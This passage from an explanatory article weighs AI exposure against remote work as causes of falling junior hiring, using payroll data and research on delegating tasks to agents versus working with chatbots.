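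The two explanations are also hard to separate in any dataset, because AI exposure and suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77 across occupations. The regression has to rely on the few jobs where the two differ, such as lawyers (suited to remote work, with relatively low AI exposure) and receptionists (the reverse). Forklightning notes that junior hiring fell more in jobs of the first kind. But in the payroll data, young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that nobody can do from home, which remote work alone doesn't explain.

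A regression of this kind also tends to attribute more to whichever cause the researchers measure better. Remote work appears directly in job advertisements, while AI exposure is a rating of what a model could do, which may differ from what firms use it for. The regression could therefore attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Neither study used random assignment, and firms that moved to remote work may also have been quicker to adopt AI.

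### Why unemployment may not rise

Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This is compatible with a 19% gap, because a graduate who can't get a marketing job and works in a shop instead is still employed. People who stay at university or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed either. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only 1.9% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. Graduate unemployment is therefore a good test for mass job losses, but it doesn't reliably show whether graduates are getting the jobs they trained for.

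Youth unemployment in general has risen since the pandemic. Research from the New York Fed links jobs that can be done remotely to as much as 64% of that rise, according to Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026). This supports Lambert and Schindler's argument, though the effects of AI and remote work would be just as hard to separate here.

### Agents or chatbots?

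Most of these data cannot be used to separate agents from chatbots. Payroll records don't list the tools a firm uses, and when a client stops posting jobs, there is usually no record of why it no longer needed help. McKinsey asked about agents specifically, but a firm's answer that it is "scaling" agents gives little idea of how much work the agents do.

The early falls in freelance writing came in 2022 and 2023, before companies sold capable agents. The employment gap had reached 15% by July 2025, when coding agents had been on the market for only a few months and OpenAI was just releasing ChatGPT agent, so agents can't have caused most of the 19% gap. The gap grew by an average of about half a percentage point a month until July 2025, and slightly more slowly over the next 11 months as agents spread. However, employers may take longer than 11 months to change their hiring plans.

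The payroll study comes closest to separating agents from chatbots when it looks at how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. Working together had no clear effect on that age group and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. People hand over tasks to agents, but they can also ask a chatbot to write a whole letter, so the classification captures how people use AI rather than which kind of tool they use.

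To measure the effect of agents separately, researchers need to know who used which tool and when. Demirer and colleagues could compare autocomplete with agents because they had this information for programmers from Microsoft's records. They measured only code and releases, but linking such records to payrolls would show whether the teams that adopted agents went on to hire fewer junior staff.

Clients' AI agents have also begun posting jobs on the freelance site Upwork to find people for tasks the agents can't complete themselves, according to the company's chief executive, Hayden Brown, in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). As of March 2026, the agents weren't having much success.
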